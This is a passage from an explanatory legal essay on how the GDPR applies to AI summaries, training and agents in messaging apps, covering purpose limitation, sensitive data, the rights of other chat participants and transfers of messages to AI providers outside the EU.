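- the nature of the data, particularly whether it includes special-category data
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, which may include encryption or pseudonymisation

The article doesn't specify how much each factor counts. The law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* suggests that meeting even one of them may be enough. That seems too lenient, because almost any company can point to some safeguard, and encrypting Ben's messages doesn't make it less surprising if the app uses them to show him shoe ads.

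The controller doesn't need this test if the new use is based on the data subject's consent. Ben can therefore agree to a use unrelated to delivery, but Anna's consent doesn't cover his data.

The other exception is for EU or national laws that are necessary and proportionate to protect certain public interests, such as preventing crime. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a Swedish civil case in which the Court of Justice considered a change of purpose under national law. One party had to produce a staff register originally kept for tax checks. A court order for Ben's messages might similarly rest on national law, but an app can't create this exception by writing new terms.

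### Digi's forgotten database

The leading ruling on the five factors is the Court of Justice's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi is a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server fault in April 2018, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors, and forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" accessed data about some 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi reported the breach to the Hungarian data-protection authority, which fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000).

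Digi had collected the data to enter into and carry out subscription contracts. It argued that the copy served the same purpose because it kept the data accessible until the errors were fixed. The authority said testing was a separate purpose. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges, but strongly suggested that the two purposes were compatible even if they differed.

The Court's main reason was that errors in a customer database can harm the service customers signed up for. The tests were therefore specifically linked to the customers' contracts, and customers could expect their provider to fix such errors. The Court also saw no indication that the data was sensitive, that the copying itself had harmed customers or that safeguards were missing, though it told the Hungarian judges to check. More generally, it said that the five factors reflect the need for a "specific,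 logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes.

Digi, however, kept the copy for nearly 18 months. A company may keep identifiable data only for as long as its purpose requires, and the Court considered it irrelevant that Digi had forgotten to delete it. Bird & Bird report that the Budapest court annulled the authority's first decision, but that keeping the database until September 2019 still breached this rule. A messaging company that copies chats to find a bug should therefore set a deletion date when it makes the copy.

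### From a requested summary to advertising

No court has applied these factors to AI in a messaging app. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models leaves Article 6(4) to the national authorities. The results below are therefore predictions, starting with the use that seems closest to delivering Ben's message.

**A summary Anna requests** is probably compatible. The app delivers the messages so that Anna can read them, and a summary helps her do that. Only she receives it, and the effect on Ben is small if the AI provider deletes the prompt after answering. But the link between the purposes is looser than in *Digi*, because the app can deliver messages without summarising them. The result could change if the app sends far more of the chat than the summary requires, or has told Ben that no company can read what he writes.

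**Automatic summaries** are borderline. They have the same link to delivery, but Ben has less reason to expect them. He may expect Anna to use some tool on a long chat, but he probably doesn't expect the app to run every chat through another company's model in case somebody wants a summary. Far more text also reaches the provider. Automatic summaries are probably compatible if the model runs on Anna's phone, but probably not if the app sends every chat to an outside provider in readable form.

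**Abuse detection** may be allowed, depending on what the app looks for and what it does when it finds something. Spam and malware make a messaging service worse for everyone, so filtering them resembles Digi's repairs, and most people expect it. In this respect a spam filter is closer to delivery than a summary is. But the consequences for Ben can be much worse if the app closes his account or shows one of his jokes to a human moderator. A narrow filter for spam, malware and fraud is probably compatible if people can challenge mistakes. Searching private chats for anything that violates the AI provider's own content policy is much harder to connect with delivering messages.

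**Improving the app's own feature** can mean repairing it or training it. If the feature keeps returning empty summaries, *Digi* supports copying a few failed requests to find out why. Private chats are more likely to contain sensitive details than the customer records in *Digi*, so engineers should first try invented chats or examples that users choose to report.

Training the app's summariser on everyone's messages goes further. The EDPB, in discussing what people can expect from a model in use, considers it relevant whether the processing affects only the person's own service or changes the service for all customers. Remembering that Anna likes short summaries affects only her service, whereas training on Ben's messages uses them to improve summaries for strangers. The app's operator can reply that a feature has to improve to remain useful, and on Bird & Bird's reading the link alone might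 be enough. But *Digi* was about correcting errors, not improving a feature that already works. Training on Ben's messages is probably incompatible with the purpose for which they were collected, though the operator has a reasonable case for using Anna's ratings.

**Training the AI provider's general model** is almost certainly incompatible. The model may write computer code or answer a stranger's questions about tax, which is unrelated to delivering Ben's message. Ben has no relationship with the provider, and the training is hard to undo. Replacing names is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't create a link between the purposes. The DPC's objection to training on private messages is consistent with this conclusion, although it doesn't mention purpose limitation.

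The provider might instead rely on Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, which treats later use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are appropriate safeguards. Training extracts statistical patterns from text, but under Recital 162 the result of statistical processing is aggregate data, not personal data. A model that can reproduce details of somebody's hospital appointment doesn't fit that description. The research argument is stronger for a university studying how people write than for a company building a product, though research under the GDPR is a broad category that includes privately funded work.

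**Advertising** based on the content of messages is incompatible unless the people concerned consent. It has no link to delivery, and it uses what Ben told Anna to influence one of them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice said that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent. Ben has even less reason to expect it in a private chat. Advertising and training would both need Ben's consent, though training is arguably harder to justify because an app can stop showing an advertisement but can't easily undo training.

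### Compatible uses and legal bases

If a regulator agrees that Anna's summary is compatible with delivery, the app's operator might cite Recital 50 of the GDPR, under which a compatible use requires "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". Taken literally, this means that an app that may deliver Ben's messages may also summarise them without showing a legitimate interest in doing so.

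*Digi* makes this risky. Recitals help to interpret a law but aren't binding rules. The Court used Recital 50 to explain the five factors, but it didn't adopt that sentence in its reasoning. It said that any processing must comply with the principles in Article 5 and also satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. The original basis might satisfy Article 6 for the new use too, so this doesn't quite settle the matter. The academic article *Quo Vadis Purpose Limitation* says that the way EU law now expresses the purpose-limitation principle raises questions about what the compatible-use rule is for.

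The recital and the ruling are consistent if the original legal basis covers a later use only when that use meets the conditions of that basis. A contract to deliver messages covers what is necessary to deliver them, and summaries aren't necessary for that. If the app relied on legitimate interest for delivery, it must weigh the interests again, because sending messages to an AI provider affects Ben differently. So the app should identify a legal basis for each AI use, even if the use is compatible with the original purpose.

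A new legal basis also doesn't make an incompatible use lawful, unless that basis is consent or a law of the kind described above. The final GDPR is stricter than the Commission's original proposal, which would have allowed incompatible uses on any new legal basis except legitimate interest. A company therefore can't justify training on old messages just by showing a legitimate interest in better AI. The Council's proposed Article 88bis, as Cornelißen describes it, concerns the legal basis, so it wouldn't obviously remove this obstacle.

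### Passing messages to a separate controller

If the AI provider is a separate controller and not the app's processor, both companies have a purpose to justify.

The app needs a legal basis for disclosing the messages and must show that the disclosure is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The provider needs its own legal basis for what it does next. Receiving the messages counts as collecting them, so the provider must have specified its purpose by then, and it must compare any later use with that purpose. A provider that received chats to detect fraud can't start training on them just because it already has them.

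The provider could argue that the app's original purpose doesn't bind it, because Article 6(4) refers to the purpose for which the data "have been collected" without specifying by whom. If that were right, a company could escape purpose limitation by passing data to somebody else. Even then, the app would have to justify the disclosure, and it could hardly do so if it knew that the provider wanted the messages for training.

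The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping divide responsibility in a similar way. The EDPB says that if one company scrapes data and another later trains a model on it, in principle each is responsible for its own processing and the scraper isn't responsible for the re-use. That may change if the two companies planned the scraping and training together, as an app and a provider might do with chats.

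### How precisely a company must describe an AI purpose

A purpose such as "improving our services with AI" is too vague to compare with another purpose. The EDPB says in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities should expect some detail even while a company is still developing a model. This may include the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether the company will use it internally or sell it. If the company doesn't yet know exactly how it will use the model, it should at least explain what it already knows about the context.

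General-purpose models are difficult to describe in this way because their developers don't know everything that people will do with them. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that the draft scraping guidelines address this problem, unlike the earlier opinion. The EDPB recommends that developers state their objective in developing the model, particularly whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. A statement such as "We are developing a commercial model to offer to other companies" might therefore be enough.

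A messaging company shouldn't rely too much on this recommendation. It comes from the guidelines' section on legitimate interest, and the EDPB distinguishes an interest from a purpose. The guidelines are also a draft, open to public comment until 30 October 2026. They cover data that developers scrape from outside sources on the public web, and expressly exclude an organisation's own data.

The operator of a messaging app knows what the messages are and can contact the people who write them, so a regulator could reasonably expect it to give more detail. The operator might say, for example, "We use the instructions you type to the assistant, but not other people's messages, to train the model that writes summaries in this app." Ben could tell from this that his messages are excluded, and a regulator could check whether that was true.

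### New terms and old messages

Companies often add AI to their terms years after people began using a service. A new notice can add a purpose for messages sent from then on, if the company has a legal basis for it, but it can't change the purpose for which the app collected earlier messages. To put those to the new use, the company has to show that it is compatible with the original purpose, get consent or rely on a law that allows it.

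Article 13(3) GDPR still requires a controller to tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it. But the EDPB warns that people don't necessarily expect a use just because the company has met its duty to inform them or mentioned AI training in its privacy policy. An announcement in March might make a summary in April less surprising, but it hardly affects what Ben expected when he wrote to Anna in 2019.

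Notice is more useful if people can act on it. The EDPB suggests that developers leave a reasonable period between collecting a training dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights. That could count as a safeguard for a borderline use, such as improving the app's own feature. It is unlikely to justify training a general model, because waiting does not make that purpose any more closely related to delivering messages. The company also does not get consent by announcing that anyone who keeps using the app agrees.

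The company's past statements also matter. In one of the draft guidelines' examples, a platform blocks scrapers and states that it doesn't allow the use of its users' data to develop AI. The EDPB concludes that those users can't reasonably expect outsiders to scrape their data for that purpose. If a messaging app made the same promise when Ben wrote his messages, he had at least as much reason to believe that the app itself wouldn't hand them over. New terms can end the promise for the future, but Ben wrote the old messages while it applied.

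Some correspondents will never see the new terms. Ben, for example, may have deleted his account in 2022, while his messages remain in Anna's chat. To use old chats for a purpose that requires his consent, the app would have to leave out everything he wrote. Excluding messages sent before a cut-off date wouldn't be enough on its own, because Anna may quote one of his old messages in a new one.

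## Sensitive details and the rights of other people in the chat

Processing the information about Ben's hospital appointment requires more than a compatible purpose and a legal basis under Article 6, because it is health data. Article 9(1) GDPR bans processing special-category data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. Special-category data are data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify people.

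### Why almost every chat contains sensitive data

Friends often mention sensitive details in chats. "Can't do Thursday, I've got physio" is about Ben's health, and "see you after Mass" probably reveals his religion. The Court of Justice (CJEU) has read Article 9 broadly, so the ban can cover a message even if the sensitive detail is only implied.

The leading case, *OT* (August 2022), came from Lithuania. An anti-corruption law there required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A reader who sees that a man's partner is called Tomas can work out the man's sexual orientation, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. The Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction.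 Article 9 may therefore cover a message in which Ben writes that he and Mark are choosing a bed for their new flat.

Data can count as sensitive even if what it reveals about a person is uncertain. In *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024), a pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and the Court treated the orders as health data even if the medicine needed no prescription and the buyer might have been shopping for somebody else. *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an idea for narrowing the definition of sensitive data as a step back from this ruling. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, called changes to the provision "concerning". The Commission's published proposal left the definition unchanged and added an exception for AI.

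The CJEU gave its broadest reading of the ban on processing special-category data in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023). It held that the ban applies if the processing allows sensitive information to be revealed about a user "or any other natural person". A remark by Ben about his mother's chemotherapy therefore counts, although she isn't in the chat. The ban applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. If a company collects a set of data as a whole and can't separate the sensitive items at that point, the ban covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. The ban would then cover all 200 messages in a prompt that contains 199 about football and one about a hospital.

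### Why legitimate interest isn't enough

A company that processes sensitive data needs an exception from Article 9(2) as well as a legal basis from Article 6. Neither legitimate interest nor a contract is among the exceptions. Most of the exceptions cover matters such as employment law, medical care, court claims and public health, which are unrelated to summarising a chat.

One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Ben wrote to one person, so the exception doesn't apply to his messages. It might not apply even if he had talked about his illness on television. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the CJEU held that Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, obtained from outside its platform, for personalised advertising.

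That leaves explicit consent, which is the usual exception for consumer services. It must meet all the ordinary conditions for consent and also take the form of an express statement, so tapping "Summarise" is probably too little. The app could ask Anna to confirm that she agrees to another company processing what she has written about her health. Her answer would cover her own data, but Ben has made no such statement. (The ePrivacy Directive may require his consent separately, and an app that asks him could cover both laws on one screen.)

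Taken at face value, these rulings mean the app breaks the law whenever it summarises a chat in which Ben mentions a medical appointment. Neither a careful contract with the AI provider nor sealed hardware changes that, because a model still processes the message. The Belgian authority applied the same rule when it required explicit consent for training a chatbot on sensitive conversations.

### Filters and narrower readings

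An app could try to filter sensitive passages out of the prompt. *Meta Platforms* doesn't prevent this, since the rule about mixed data applies where the company can't separate the items. The best place for the filter is Anna's phone, where it can sort the text before any company receives it.

But a filter has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a chat contains ten sensitive messages and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, at least one message gets through in about 40% of such chats (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a 99% filter the figure is still almost 10%, and a single sensitive message is enough to trigger the ban. Real filters probably do worse on hints such as "No wine for me until March", which contains no medical word but which most friends would understand.

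Others argue that the broad reading of Article 9 can't be right. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that anyone who processes vast quantities of data inevitably collects some sensitive information, and that the broad reading would make large-scale AI training "permanently unlawful". This argument isn't conclusive for training, because legislators may have wanted to keep some kinds of data out of large collections. It is more persuasive for inference, because the broad reading would also cover a program that translates Anna's email or makes it searchable, and regulators don't treat every such program as illegal.

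Supporters of a narrower reading can also cite *GC and Others* (September 2019), a case about search engines. Google can't check every web page it indexes for sensitive details. The CJEU held that the ban applies to a search engine, but only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, the search engine examines a result when the person concerned asks for its removal. The Cologne court borrowed this reasoning in 2025 when it refused to stop Meta from training on public posts. For sensitive data about people other than the author, it thought the ban took effect only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data.

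The EDPB took a similar approach in its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance. According to the Board, filming somebody in a wheelchair doesn't automatically count as processing health data, but it does if the operator uses the footage to deduce facts about the person's health. A summariser likewise isn't meant specifically to find out about Ben's health.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The Board wrote its guidelines before *Meta Platforms*, in which the Court said that the company's aim doesn't matter. A search engine leads to pages that anyone can find, so the people concerned can discover the problem and complain, whereas Ben can't search an AI provider's logs. The narrower reading is defensible for a summary that Anna requests and the provider deletes at once, but an app that relies on this reading takes a real legal risk. The reading is much weaker for training on private chats, because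 sensitive content is predictable there and the model may retain it.

### The proposed exception for leftover data

The Digital Omnibus would deal with part of this problem through a new Article 9(2)(k). The Commission's proposal, as quoted by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), covers processing "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model. The company would first have to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data. If it still found some, it would have to remove the data, or protect them if removal required disproportionate effort.

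The member states' governments wanted tighter limits. An earlier note from the Council of the European Union suggested restricting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing. A draft recital in the Council's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), dated 19 March, added that a company can't use the exception if it needs the sensitive data for its purpose. The company would then have to rely on an existing exception, such as explicit consent.

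In the same consultation, Spain asked for an impact assessment and regular checks that the safeguards work, and suggested measures such as automatic filters during collection and reviews of samples. Latvia objected to making an exception for one technology, because the GDPR is supposed to be technologically neutral. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted the scope clarified, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

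According to Cornelißen, the Council agreed in October that training data may contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue, and that companies may not collect such data on purpose. Under that agreement, a company that finds sensitive data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

This would help developers who collect text from millions of web pages more than it would help a messaging app. A provider that decides to train on private chats knows they are full of details about illness, sex and religion, so it can hardly call those details residual. The exception also fits Anna's summary badly. If she wants to know whether Ben is coming on Saturday, the answer may depend on the hospital appointment, so the model would have to use that sensitive detail to write a useful summary.

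A Council draft from May would have settled that more clearly. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the exception would not cover data that companies collect through "prompts", which is how a chat reaches the model. Cornelißen's account of the October position doesn't mention this limit. If the final law leaves it out, AI providers will find it easier to argue that the exception covers what users paste into an assistant.

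### Telling Ben, and telling his sister

Whatever the chat contains, its other participants also have rights, which they can use only if they know what is happening to their data. The GDPR requires companies to inform people under Article 13 when they collect data from the person concerned, and under Article 14 when they get it from somebody else.

In an ordinary cloud chat, the app receives Ben's messages from Ben, so Article 13 applies to the app. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the app first gets readable text from Anna's phone, so Article 14 fits better. Article 14 also applies to the company behind an agent that Anna connects, and to anyone who processes the sister's address.

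The difference matters because Article 13 excuses a company from informing people only if they already have the information, while Article 14 has more exceptions, including one where informing people is impossible or would involve disproportionate effort. Unless an exception applies, the company must tell people who it is, what kinds of data it uses, what it does with them and on what legal basis, who receives them, and where it got the data. It must do this within a month, or by the time it first discloses the data to someone else if that is sooner. Ben should therefore receive a notice about an AI summary before the app sends the first prompt to the provider.

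The app can't plausibly claim that informing Ben is too much effort when he uses the same app, since a line in the chat with the provider's name and a link would be enough. An agent company has a better argument. It may have the addresses of a thousand people who once wrote to Anna, and a message to all of them would be unwelcome and would reveal something about her. It could still have the agent notify the people whose chats it opens.

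The exception probably applies to Ben's sister. To inform her, the app would have to work out who she is and how to reach her, which means processing more of her data than the summary needs. Article 14(5)(b) still requires the company to take appropriate measures to protect people it doesn't inform, including making the information public. The app could publish a page about its AI features that people without an account can read, and could remove street addresses from prompts unless Anna asks about them.

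The *DPC AI Insights Report* page introduces a September 2026 study of how Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervised AI products between 2021 and 2025. Most of the cases ended in recommendations to the company. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that the study covered around 180 products and services and that 72% of the supervision unit's decisions involved transparency issues.

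Some companies had kept quiet for reasons they thought legitimate. For example, a fraudster who learns how a detection system works may be able to avoid it. That reason doesn't apply to a summary button. The DPC also told companies that a later explanation doesn't make up for failing to inform people before the processing starts.

It criticised notices that are hard to find, that don't address the users concerned, or that belong to features those users don't use. The last criticism closely fits Ben's situation. If AI summaries are explained only in the settings for that feature, Anna may read the explanation, but Ben has no reason to open that page.

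### Finding out who received the messages

Without waiting for a notice, Ben can use Article 15 to ask any controller whether it processes his data. If it does, he can get a copy and information about the purpose, the source and the recipients. The controller normally has a month to answer and can't charge him for a first copy.

The right to learn the recipients' names comes from *Österreichische Post* (January 2023). A man asked the Austrian postal company who had received his data. It told him it offered data to business customers for marketing, and during the court case it listed categories such as mail-order firms, IT companies, charities and political parties. The CJEU held that categories weren't enough unless the company couldn't identify the actual recipients or could show that his request was manifestly unfounded or excessive. Without names, he couldn't check whether the disclosures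 were lawful or use his rights against the recipients.

If the app's own assistant wrote the summary, Ben should ask the company that runs the app. The company can easily name its AI provider and the provider's sub-processors, but it may find it harder to say whether and when it sent his messages. In *Pankki S* (June 2023), a former bank customer wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn the dates and purposes of the look-ups, though not normally the names of the bank's employees. By analogy, Ben could ask on which days the app sent his messages to a model and why.

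To be able to answer Ben, the app could keep a record of the date, the chat and the provider, without the message text. In a chat between two people, the answer also shows Ben that Anna used the feature. The app has to consider her privacy, but it would be hard to justify hiding from Ben what happened to his own messages. In a group of forty, the app could leave out who used the feature.

If Anna connected an agent, Ben has to ask the agent company, and may first have to ask Anna which company it is. She doesn't have to tell him as long as the exemption for personal activities covers her. The agent company may then reply that it can't tell which of its data concern him. Under Article 11, it can't refuse on that ground if he supplies enough information to identify himself, such as the phone number he uses to write to Anna.

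Cornelißen reports that the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests. A single question about AI providers should not count as either, but a monthly request for every log entry might.

### Objecting

If a company relies on legitimate interest, Ben can object under Article 21 by citing his particular situation, such as his illness or his work as a lawyer who sometimes writes to Anna about confidential matters. He can also require the company to restrict its use of the data while it considers the objection (Article 18(1)(d)).

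The company may then continue only on compelling grounds, which are hard to imagine for a summary, since Anna can read the messages herself and loses only some time. The app could therefore avoid a lot of arguing by offering an opt-out switch that doesn't ask Ben for reasons. Anna's summary could say that it leaves out one participant. The app must remember Ben's choice, and an agent company would similarly have to keep his number or email address on a list of people whose messages its agent skips.

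If the AI provider trains on the chats for its own purposes, Ben must object to the provider as well. He may already have switched off training in his own account there, but that setting usually applies to what he types himself and may not cover his words when Anna pastes them into her account. If the provider accepts objections only through account settings, people without an account can't object.

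The DPC devotes a separate chapter of its September report to the right to object. Its dealings with Meta in 2025 over training AI on public posts show what it expects in practice. After the DPC raised concerns, Meta made its objection form easier to use and gave people longer notice. Both changes matter because people can't exercise the right if they don't find the form or don't hear about the deadline in time.

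### Deleting messages before and after training

Under Article 17, Ben can demand erasure if, for example, the company no longer needs his data, has processed it unlawfully or has to accept his objection. How much his demand achieves depends on where the messages are.

While Anna is exempt, the GDPR doesn't let Ben force her to delete the copy on her phone. The app may also still need the copy in her cloud account to provide her with the service. Neither point justifies keeping old prompts. If the app is the controller, Ben should ask it to delete any prompts and stored summaries that contain his messages, and it must instruct the AI provider to do the same. Article 19 requires a controller to tell every recipient about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

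Many messaging apps let people delete a message for everyone in the chat. Ben would reasonably think that this removes it everywhere, but a copy may remain in the AI provider's log. The app could also delete any prompts that contain the message. The simplest solution is for the provider to keep no prompts.

Messages that the provider has put aside for training are still ordinary files, and it can delete them. After training, it has three main options, none of them good:

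- It can train the model again without Ben's messages. This removes their influence, but for a large model it may cost many millions of euros.
- It can adjust the finished model so that it no longer reproduces them. Researchers call this unlearning, and it is difficult to prove that it has worked.
- It can filter the answers. The model then still contains whatever it learned, but users don't see it.

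Filters can also block too much. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it by blocking everything about the person. For someone as obscure as Ben, that might be acceptable.

A developer doesn't have to erase anything from its model if it can show that the model is anonymous, but otherwise it may have to. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 says that if a company developed a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the data set or, where that isn't possible, the whole data set or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, so a regulator would be unlikely to make a company destroy a widely used model over one hospital appointment, but might well do so if the company had trained it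 on millions of private chats without a legal basis.

A realistic response to a single request is to remove Ben's messages from the training data, filter them out of the current model's answers and not use them to train the next model. Even this requires the provider to know which messages went into which training run. Removing all names beforehand and keeping no record of the sources can protect Ben from some harm, but the provider may then be unable to tell him whether the model learned from his messages.

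## When the AI provider is outside the EU

An app that has a legal basis, the necessary consent and a careful contract can still break the GDPR because its AI provider is in California or Beijing. Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50) sets extra conditions for sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These conditions are meant to keep Ben's messages protected after they leave the area. The contract between the app and the provider can't guarantee this, because it doesn't bind a foreign government that wants to read the messages.

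### The three routes

The easiest route is an adequacy decision (Article 45), in which the European Commission finds that a country's law and practice protect personal data to a level "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The app can then send messages to a provider there much as it would to one in France. Switzerland and Japan have such decisions, but China doesn't.

Without an adequacy decision, the app needs one of the safeguards in Article 46, usually standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms from the European Commission that the app and the provider both sign. The clauses differ for processors and controllers, so a provider that trains AI on the messages for its own purposes needs a different version from one that only summarises them for the app. The people whose data is transferred can enforce many of the clauses, even though they didn't sign them.

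In *Schrems II* (July 2020), the Court of Justice held that a company using the clauses must also check whether the destination country's law lets the provider keep its promises. If the authorities there can demand more data than EU law allows, the company must add protections that solve the problem or not send the data.

Encryption does little here, because an ordinary model needs readable text. In its 2021 recommendations on such measures, the EDPB said it couldn't think of an effective technical measure for a cloud provider that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers in practice. (Sealed hardware might now be one, if nobody in that country can get at the text.)

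The last route is the exceptions in Article 49, but none of them suits an app that sends thousands of prompts an hour. One requires explicit consent from a person whom the company has warned about the risks, and Anna can't consent for Ben. Another covers transfers that a contract requires, but Recital 111 limits it to occasional ones. A company can also invoke "compelling" legitimate interests, but only for a transfer that isn't repetitive and concerns few people, and it must notify the data-protection authority.

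If Anna connects a foreign AI agent herself, Chapter V of the GDPR may not cover the step in which her messages go to the agent company. Under the EDPB's guidelines on transfers, a controller or processor must send the data to another company abroad or make it available there, and Anna is normally neither in her private life. The GDPR can still apply to the agent company if it offers its service to people in the EU. If Anna's contract is with the company's Irish subsidiary, and the subsidiary then passes the text to its American parent, the subsidiary is making a transfer.

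### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Commission's adequacy decision for the United States, adopted in July 2023, covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. To join, a company publicly commits to a set of data-protection principles, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026. A messaging company should therefore check that its AI provider is on the public list of participants.

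The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of US surveillance. President Biden therefore issued an executive order in 2022 that limits what intelligence agencies may collect, and a new Data Protection Review Court can examine complaints from Europeans.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the review court isn't independent and that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his case (T-553/23) on 3 September 2025. It found the review court independent because, among other protections, the US Attorney General can dismiss its judges only for cause. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* reports that the court read *Schrems II* as requiring at least judicial review after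 bulk collection, and found that US law provides it.

The General Court assessed US law as it stood in July 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) objects that the Court of Justice has previously considered the situation at the time of the proceedings. The General Court's approach is the usual one in actions to annul a decision, whereas the Court of Justice struck down the two earlier frameworks in cases referred by national courts. But the ruling therefore gives little assurance about anything the US government has changed since July 2023.

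Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. He again attacks the rules on appointing and dismissing the judges, and the lack of prior authorisation for bulk collection. He also argues that a court created by executive rules isn't "established by law", and objects that the President can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk. The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026. Privacy Company, a consultancy, expected in its commentary *Latombe v. European Commission* that any appeal would take at least 18 months, which would mean a judgment in spring 2027 at the earliest.

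On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court created a new problem by holding in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. Writing on the EDPB's behalf, Talus (2026) pointed out in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* that the Commission had relied on the commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked it to assess the consequences. In a letter to the Commission, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), noyb argues that EU law requires an independent regulator, that the US constitution now forbids one, and that the same reasoning destroys the independence of the Data Protection Review Court.

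At a conference in November, the US official who runs the framework saw no practical impact, because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. A European Commission official called the matter an "ongoing assessment" but largely shared the US official's confidence, Duball reports.

In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, Christakis, Propp and Swire dispute noyb's argument about the review court. They say the ruling stops Congress from limiting the President's power to dismiss officials, but the executive branch itself made the rules that protect the review court's judges. The Supreme Court also left open how far its reasoning applies to adjudicators, and it preserved protections for lower-ranking officers, a category in which Christakis, Propp and Swire place the judges.

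Christakis and his co-authors have a stake in the argument, since in 2022 they proposed basing the court on executive rules, but their reading of the ruling seems better. noyb's other point is harder to answer, because a later president can revoke an executive order, so Ben's protection lasts only as long as the White House keeps the rules. Christakis and his co-authors reply that the rules bind the executive until it formally repeals them, and that the Commission can make adequacy depend on those rules.

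### What happens to the messages if the framework falls

For now, the app can rely on the framework. Even noyb accepts that the decision remains in force until the Commission repeals it or a court annuls it. After an annulment, an app with no other safeguard would have to stop sending messages to its US provider. The Court of Justice allowed no grace period in 2020, so noyb wants a repeal with transition periods.

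An app that has also signed standard contractual clauses would be safer, but how much safer depends on why the framework is invalidated. Christakis and colleagues distinguish two parts of the adequacy decision: how the US supervises companies, and how it limits government access to data. If the Court objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, the clauses would remain valid, because European authorities supervise the app that sends the data and Ben can enforce the clauses himself. The executive order's limits on surveillance also protect data transferred under the clauses.

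If the Court instead found the limits on surveillance inadequate, the clauses would be vulnerable for the same reason as the framework. The app would need extra protections for text that the provider must be able to read, and for an ordinary server there may be none. It could then move summaries to Anna's phone, use a European provider that US authorities can't compel to hand over data, or switch summaries off. Losing summaries would annoy Anna, but a messaging app can do without them much more easily than a bank can do without its cloud servers.

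Under the standard clauses, a provider in the United States must return or delete the messages it has already received if the app ends the contract because the provider can't comply. That works for prompts and logs, but not for a model already trained on them.

### DeepSeek and TikTok

China has no adequacy decision, so an app that sends messages to a Chinese provider needs standard contractual clauses and a convincing assessment of Chinese law. European authorities have doubted that companies can produce a convincing one.

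Italy's data-protection authority was the first to act against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company whose privacy policy said it stored users' data in China. When the authority asked what data it collected and on what legal basis, DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

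In May 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for transferring users' data to China, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German stores. It did none of these, so in June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. She said DeepSeek hadn't shown convincingly that German users' data had protection equivalent to the EU's in China, where the authorities have extensive access to companies' data and people lack the enforceable rights they have in the EU.

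Both cases concerned people who typed into DeepSeek's own chatbot. It is debatable whether that counts as a transfer under the EDPB's definition, because no European company sends the data. An app that passed Ben's messages to DeepSeek would be in a weaker position, because it would clearly be the exporter and would have to provide the missing evidence itself.

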